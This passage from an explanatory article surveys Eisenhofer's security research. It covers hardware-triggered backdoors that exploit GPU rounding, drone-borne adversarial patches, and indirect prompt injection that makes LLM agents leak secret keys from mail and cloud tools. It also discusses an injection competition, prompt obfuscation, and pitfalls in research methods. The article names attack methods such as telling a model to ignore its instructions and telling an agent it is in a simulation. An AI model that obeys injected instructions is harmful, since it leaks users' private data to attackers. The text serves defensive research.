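The attack always failed for one pair, the two A100s running ResNet, because their calculations matched to the last bit. Möller and colleagues report success rates above 94% for all other pairs, which is slightly too high. Their table gives averages over each GPU's partners, and the average for the Vision Transformer on the H100 is 94% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so some pairs must have been lower. For ResNet and EfficientNet, the attack succeeded every time on all pairs whose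 calculations differed. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the tampering.

On the other two models, the attack could also tell the two A100s apart. The chips are identical, but dividing the GPU with software had changed the arithmetic enough to distinguish them. A company could therefore be exposed even if it buys only one type of GPU.

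It is harder to make the backdoor work on exactly one setup and stay inactive on all others. This succeeded in 90–99% of runs for ResNet and EfficientNet, but in only 64–93% for the Vision Transformer.

To find out where the differences arise, the team ran the first few layers of a model on one GPU, copied the intermediate result to another and finished the calculation there. In the Vision Transformer, most of the difference came from the first layer, the only one with a convolution. In the other two models, it built up gradually. Fixing the first layer would not protect the Vision Transformer, because on some pairs of GPUs that layer gave identical results and the attack still worked, using smaller differences elsewhere.

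#### Limits and defences

The attacker must be able to alter the model and choose the pictures in advance. Each additional picture makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to move the boundary in another place without damaging the model. The success rate stayed above 50% with up to four pictures, but the attack was no longer effective with five.

The chosen picture also has to reach the model almost unchanged. The backdoors kept working with noise of up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps the number format allows, but weakened quickly beyond that. For typical pixel values, this amount of noise is far less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. An attacker who can upload a file may be able to deliver the picture this precisely, but someone who holds a picture up to a camera almost certainly cannot.

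Processing several pictures together, as many operators do to save time, is an unreliable defence because nearly all the backdoors survived or nearly none did, depending on the model, the GPUs and the number of pictures. Switching from 32-bit numbers to a mix that includes a less precise format removed most of the backdoors. Fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little further, worked best. A single step used 256 clean pictures.

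| Share of backdoors still working | ResNet | EfficientNet | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After switching to mixed precision | about 10% | about 20% | about 25% |
| After one fine-tuning step | 0.34% | 0.00% | 5.98% |
| After three fine-tuning steps | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.62% |

Fine-tuning is cheap, but many companies use a downloaded model as it is and so don't benefit. The team also measured how many finished backdoors survived fine-tuning when the attackers had not prepared for it, whereas the attackers who tested Dompteur had adapted to the defence. An attacker who expects fine-tuning might build a backdoor that lasts longer.

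Möller and colleagues chose all five setups from Nvidia so that differences between manufacturers' software would not influence the results. They expect that mixing manufacturers would give an attacker more to exploit, but they did not test this.

The results do not show whether the attack works on language models. An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, while a language model builds text by repeatedly choosing a word or part of a word, so one different choice can change everything that follows. This could make language models more sensitive to rounding. But an attacker would usually want a particular harmful text, not just a different one, and nothing in the image tests suggests that rounding errors allow such fine control. The closest evidence is from the Vision Transformer, which shares its basic design with language models. The attack was least selective on that model,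 but more of its backdoors survived the defences.

Researchers have begun to study numerical differences in language models directly. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) covers how outputs change with numerical precision. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), which Rieck's group wrote without Eisenhofer, is about identifying the system that runs a model. According to TU Berlin, the group's DISTEL project compares how language models behave across software and hardware to find out whether the differences affect security.

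### Patterns in front of a camera

Eisenhofer's work with the group has also extended to attacks on camera input. An adversarial patch is a pattern placed in view of a camera to mislead the model interpreting the picture, so the attacker does not need to touch the image file, the software or the processor. In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues proposed mounting a patch on a drone, which can carry it to any position in the view of a second drone that steers by camera. They compared three ways of choosing the patch and its position together, using a public model and dataset. They expected that the attacking drone could ultimately take full control of the other's movements.

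Pia Hanfeld and Wolfgang Hönig, two of the four authors, later wrote the workshop paper *Controlling Autonomous Vehicles using Continuous Adversarial Patches* with Eisenhofer, Rieck and two of Rieck's doctoral students. BIFOLD dates the paper to 15 November 2026.

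## Language-model agents and his public statements on AI security

A large language model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as email or file storage, in repeated steps. An agent reads a lot of text by strangers, because anyone can email its user, and it often has access to the user's private files. Eisenhofer's main study of this combination of strangers' text and private files is *Whispers in the Machine*, which Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) first posted as a study of "LLM-integrated systems". For DIMVA 2026, a conference on intrusions and malware, they revised it as a study of agents.

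### How prompt injection works

The company that runs an agent usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. The agent's software adds the request and any tool output, then passes everything to the model as one sequence of text, with special markers showing which part came from whom. But the markers are also text, and the model has only learned from examples to give the system prompt priority, which nothing in the software enforces.

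In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that a language model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's. The injection is indirect if the attacker hides the instructions in an email, web page or file that the user asks the agent to read. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can carry out requests in an email that an ordinary email program would only display.

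Evertz and colleagues first tried this on an assistant with access to Google Mail and Google Drive. The user asked it to summarize an email in which the attacker had hidden instructions to find a secret key in the user's files and send it back. The team ran 100 trials per setup with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

| Setup | Key stolen, Llama 8B | Key stolen, Llama 70B |
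|---|---|---|
| No rule about confidential data | 99% | 99% |
| System prompt forbids sharing it | 34% | 21% |
| Same rule, but the attacker adapts the email | 97% | 94% |

The rule helped until the attacker adapted. One of the two methods was to write the instructions in another language and have the model translate them.

### What counts as a leak

People disagree about which information is sensitive. Almost everybody would include a password, but a PDF may or may not contain bank details or a diagnosis. Evertz and colleagues avoided the problem by planting a secret, a random four-digit number, and telling the model never to reveal it. If s is the secret, x the response that the attacker receives, and E a procedure that tries to extract the secret from a response, then the model has leaked when

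E(x) = s.

The procedure first looks for the exact number. If the number is missing, a second language model checks for tool errors and for descriptions the attacker could use to work it out.

This definition gives a clear answer in nearly every trial, and a model that fails to protect a number despite explicit instructions is unlikely to do better with less obvious secrets. But the definition leaves out information that is harmful to disclose only in some contexts, such as a diagnosis that an agent may send to a doctor but not to an employer, and other kinds of damage, such as deleted files. The label "secret key" also makes the test artificial, because it makes the secret easier for the model to recognize and for the attacker to request.

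### Leaks with and without tools

Evertz and colleagues began without tools and placed the secret in the system prompt. They wrote some system prompts by hand and had a language model produce variations, 2,000 in all, so that the results would not depend on one wording. They tried 14 types of attack, including encoded text, role-play and imitations of the markers that separate the user's text from the operator's.

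On average, the attacks succeeded in 14.6% of trials on Llama 8B and 22.4% on Llama 70B, but a real attacker would use the most effective one. Telling the model to ignore its instructions worked in 91% of trials on Llama 8B. Imitating the markers worked in 82% of trials on Llama 70B but 3% on Llama 8B. Evertz and colleagues suggest that a better grasp of language can make some attacks possible, such as those that require translation.

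They also tested five defences. Two put random characters or tags around the user's text to set it apart from the system prompt. Two others use a separate model to recognise malicious text. The fifth measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of t tokens (words or parts of words), it is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Encoded text has a high perplexity, so the filter rejects anything above 1,000. An attack in ordinary English can pass.

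Defences cut the average attack success rate by a little over 40% on both models, to 8.5% on the smaller one and 12.5% on the larger one. However, some attacks worked better against a defended model. For example, pretending that the previous task had ended never worked on the undefended Llama 8B, but it succeeded in 39.6% of trials with defences.

The team then moved the secret into a tool. They used four tools (email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage) in 20 combinations: each tool alone, and 16 pairings. They built ten agents from six models. All six models received written instructions for using the tools, and four that had been specially trained to use tools also ran without those instructions.

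With a single tool, the attacker acts as the user, for example after breaking into an account. With two tools, the attacker can only place a malicious entry, such as a note, in one of them, and the secret is in the other. For the attack to succeed, the agent has to read the entry, fetch the secret and reveal it. All ten agents leaked secrets. The table gives average rates for five of the agents that followed written instructions.

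| Model | One tool, attacker acts as user | Two tools, malicious entry in one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.5% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| Phi 3 14B (Microsoft) | 56.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 32.3% | 6.1% |

The two-tool results are better evidence of a security problem. An agent cannot tell a thief who has logged in from the account's owner, and an owner may have good reason to ask for their own data. There is no similar reason for an agent to follow an instruction in a stranger's note. However, a low leak rate does not always mean that a model is secure, because the attack also fails if the agent cannot use its tools properly. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, leaked in 16.5% of single-tool trials with written instructions and in 50% when it relied on its training. Evertz and colleagues think it was too weak to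 follow the instructions properly.

For the Llama 3.1 agents that relied on their training, adding one tool raised leakage from 14.6% to 20.3% for the 8B model and from 22.4% to 63.0% for the 70B model. The rates without tools are averages over 14 attacks, six of which never worked on the 70B model, so the size of the increase depends on the baseline used. Evertz and colleagues also give a separate baseline of 3% for the 8B model and 39% for the 70B model, against which leakage rose by about 17 and 24 percentage points. Tools made the attacks more successful under both baselines, but the two models' increases are much closer under the second.

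The trials don't show whether tools cause leaks when nobody is attacking, because every single-tool trial included an attack. The only trials without an attack put ordinary questions to models without tools, and neither Llama 3.1 model leaked in 100 questions. A proper test would give agents both tools and secrets, have them do everyday work such as answering emails, and count how often a secret ends up in a message to someone else.

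### Attacks on newer agents

The six models date from 2024. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test of newer models, a public competition, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply did not reveal this to the user. In one scenario, a malicious email had to make the agent mark another message, about an urgent contract deadline, as read and omit it from its summary.

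Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are far below those in *Whispers*, but the two studies measured different things. The competition counted every attempt, including failed experiments by beginners, and it required concealment. However, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have.

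A low success rate per attempt does not protect against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). In the competition, the number of successes kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

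Later tests also found that agents remain vulnerable, at rates that vary with the model and the attack. In *LivePI* (2026), email attacks succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 attack runs against a single agent product, of which 5.6% fully succeeded. Another 2.0% or 7.3% partially succeeded, depending on the judging method. Attacks in *INFUSE* (2026) succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, but the models tested include older ones such as GPT-4o-mini. The attacks also cut that model's success rate on users' tasks from 77.5% to 62.6%.

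Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often carry over between models. Those that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, and a single template telling the agent it was in a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. They therefore call for defences in the system around the model, in addition to better training. Such defences can limit what an agent can do or keep untrusted text from influencing which steps it takes. For instance, before the model reads an email it has to summarise, the software could decide that the task requires only the email tool, so that nothing in the message can make the agent open the file storage. The competition measured the models' weaknesses, not how well such designs work or how much they would restrict what users can do with an agent.

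### Making a stolen prompt useless

System prompts are themselves a target, because companies put work into them and competitors could copy them. Attackers have extracted the prompts of thousands of commercial products. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024), which Eisenhofer co-authored, assumes that this will continue. It proposes replacing the prompt with one that has the same effect on the model but is meaningless to anyone who steals it. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025.

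The method starts with a random prompt and changes it step by step until the model answers as it would with the original. If s is the original prompt, s′ its replacement and U a set of sample requests, the method looks for the s′ that minimises

Σ ℓ(s, s′, u), summed over all requests u in U,

where ℓ measures how much the model's answers under the two prompts differ.

Pape and colleagues first built the replacement prompt, s′, from ordinary tokens. This preserved the model's behaviour but did not keep the original instructions secret. The replacement for an instruction to reply with a pirate accent was mostly gibberish, but it still contained the words "Speak pirate". When the team penalised readable text, the model's answers became less similar to the originals.

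A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers. In their better version, the team optimised these numbers directly, which produced lists that are not in the table and therefore correspond to no word. They compared the model's answers to a set of factual questions using BLEU, a score for shared words and phrases. Measured against answers with the original prompt, answers without the hidden instructions scored 18.1 and answers with the disguised prompt scored 40.3. A second set of answers with the original prompt scored 37.1 against the first, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Pape and colleagues reported the best value that each measure reached during the optimisation, which may help explain why the disguised prompt scored higher.

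The researchers also tried to recover the original prompt in three ways. An attacker who could only send requests learned nothing useful. An attacker with full access to the model and the disguised prompt could recover individual words but no meaningful text. The better version of the method requires the operator to have access to the model's internal numbers too, so it suits openly available models. The method protects only the operator's instructions. Emails and files that an agent fetches still reach the model as readable text, so the method would not have protected the secrets in the tool experiments.

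### Common mistakes in language-model security research

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers about language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper, looking for nine pitfalls that can make results misleading or impossible to reproduce. The last column of the table also includes papers that the pitfall affected only partly or very probably.

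| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers clearly affected | With partial and likely cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | Readers cannot tell exactly which version of a model the researchers used | 53 | 62 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data during training | 15 | 47 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers apply results to models they did not test | 14 | 34 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model never sees part of it | 14 | 24 |
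| Prompt sensitivity | The results depend on one wording of the prompt | 13 | 23 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 |
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on unchecked data from the internet | 3 | 20 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks it | 8 | 15 |
| Model collapse | Training on text from other models lowers quality | 10 | at least 10 |

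Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the researchers had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls in their own papers. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid. For example, a company may not reveal what it trained its model on. But naming the exact version of a model is usually easy, and none of the 62 papers that failed to do so mentioned the omission.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues repeated the secret-number test from *Whispers*, without tools, on several versions of the same models to show why versions matter. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the number in 4.6% and 16.1% of 1,000 attempts. All three versions of the newer GPT-4o leaked it in about 1% or less, so not every model of that period leaked as often as the 2024 Llama models.

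Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, also changed the results. Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 32.3% of attempts at 2 bits, 16.9% at 4 bits, 10.0% at 8 bits and 21.2% without quantisation. Two suppliers' 4-bit copies of another model, CodeLlama, leaked at rates of 15.5% and 58.2%. As with the hardware-triggered backdoors, a model's security was affected by a technical detail that descriptions of models usually leave out.

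Several of the pitfalls are relevant to *Whispers*. The revised version largely avoids model ambiguity, because it lists the identifier, quantisation and access date of all six models. But all six ran at 4 bits, so the leak rates may not hold for the models at full precision. The surrogate fallacy is a greater concern. Evertz and colleagues limit their main finding to the open models they tested, but they also write that building language models into real systems poses a fundamental risk to privacy and security. Tests on six models cannot establish that, although the later competition supports it for a wider range of models.

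The 2,000 system prompts reduce prompt sensitivity, but the leak rate for Llama 3.2 1B still changed threefold depending on how the model received its tools. Label inaccuracy could affect the minority of trials in which a language model decided whether a leak had occurred. Data poisoning and model collapse hardly matter because the team did not train the models.

### Eisenhofer's views on AI security

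In the interview with Theobald, published on 24 March 2026, Eisenhofer said that attackers usually have a larger goal than disabling a model. The email attack on the Google assistant fits this description because the attacker manipulates the model only to get a file from the user's cloud storage.

He does not expect training to solve the problem. "We are not able to make these models 100 percent reliable," he told Theobald, and he concluded that designers should limit the damage when an attack succeeds. *Dompteur* and prompt obfuscation both follow this principle. A designer could, for example, require an agent to get the user's approval before sending a file to a new address. This would make the agent less convenient, since people use agents partly to avoid approving every step.

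Eisenhofer also told Theobald to expect "a real wave of attacks" as companies build models into more of their software and connect them to other programs. The tests on newer agents support part of this prediction, because they show that attacks remain possible and that a successful one often works on several models. The tests do not show how often criminals will use such attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that their success rates do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world.

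His group's interest in the steps before and after the model follows from the same view. He said the best outcome is finding an overlooked problem with a simple and effective solution, often in the design of the surrounding system. He also prefers questions that will still matter after the current technology changes.

In the interview, he discussed security but not AI regulation or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. *Chasing Shadows* mentions regulation in one sentence, where he and his co-authors expect the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act to make companies disclose more about their training data. They welcome this because it would help researchers check whether a model was trained on the data they want to test it on.
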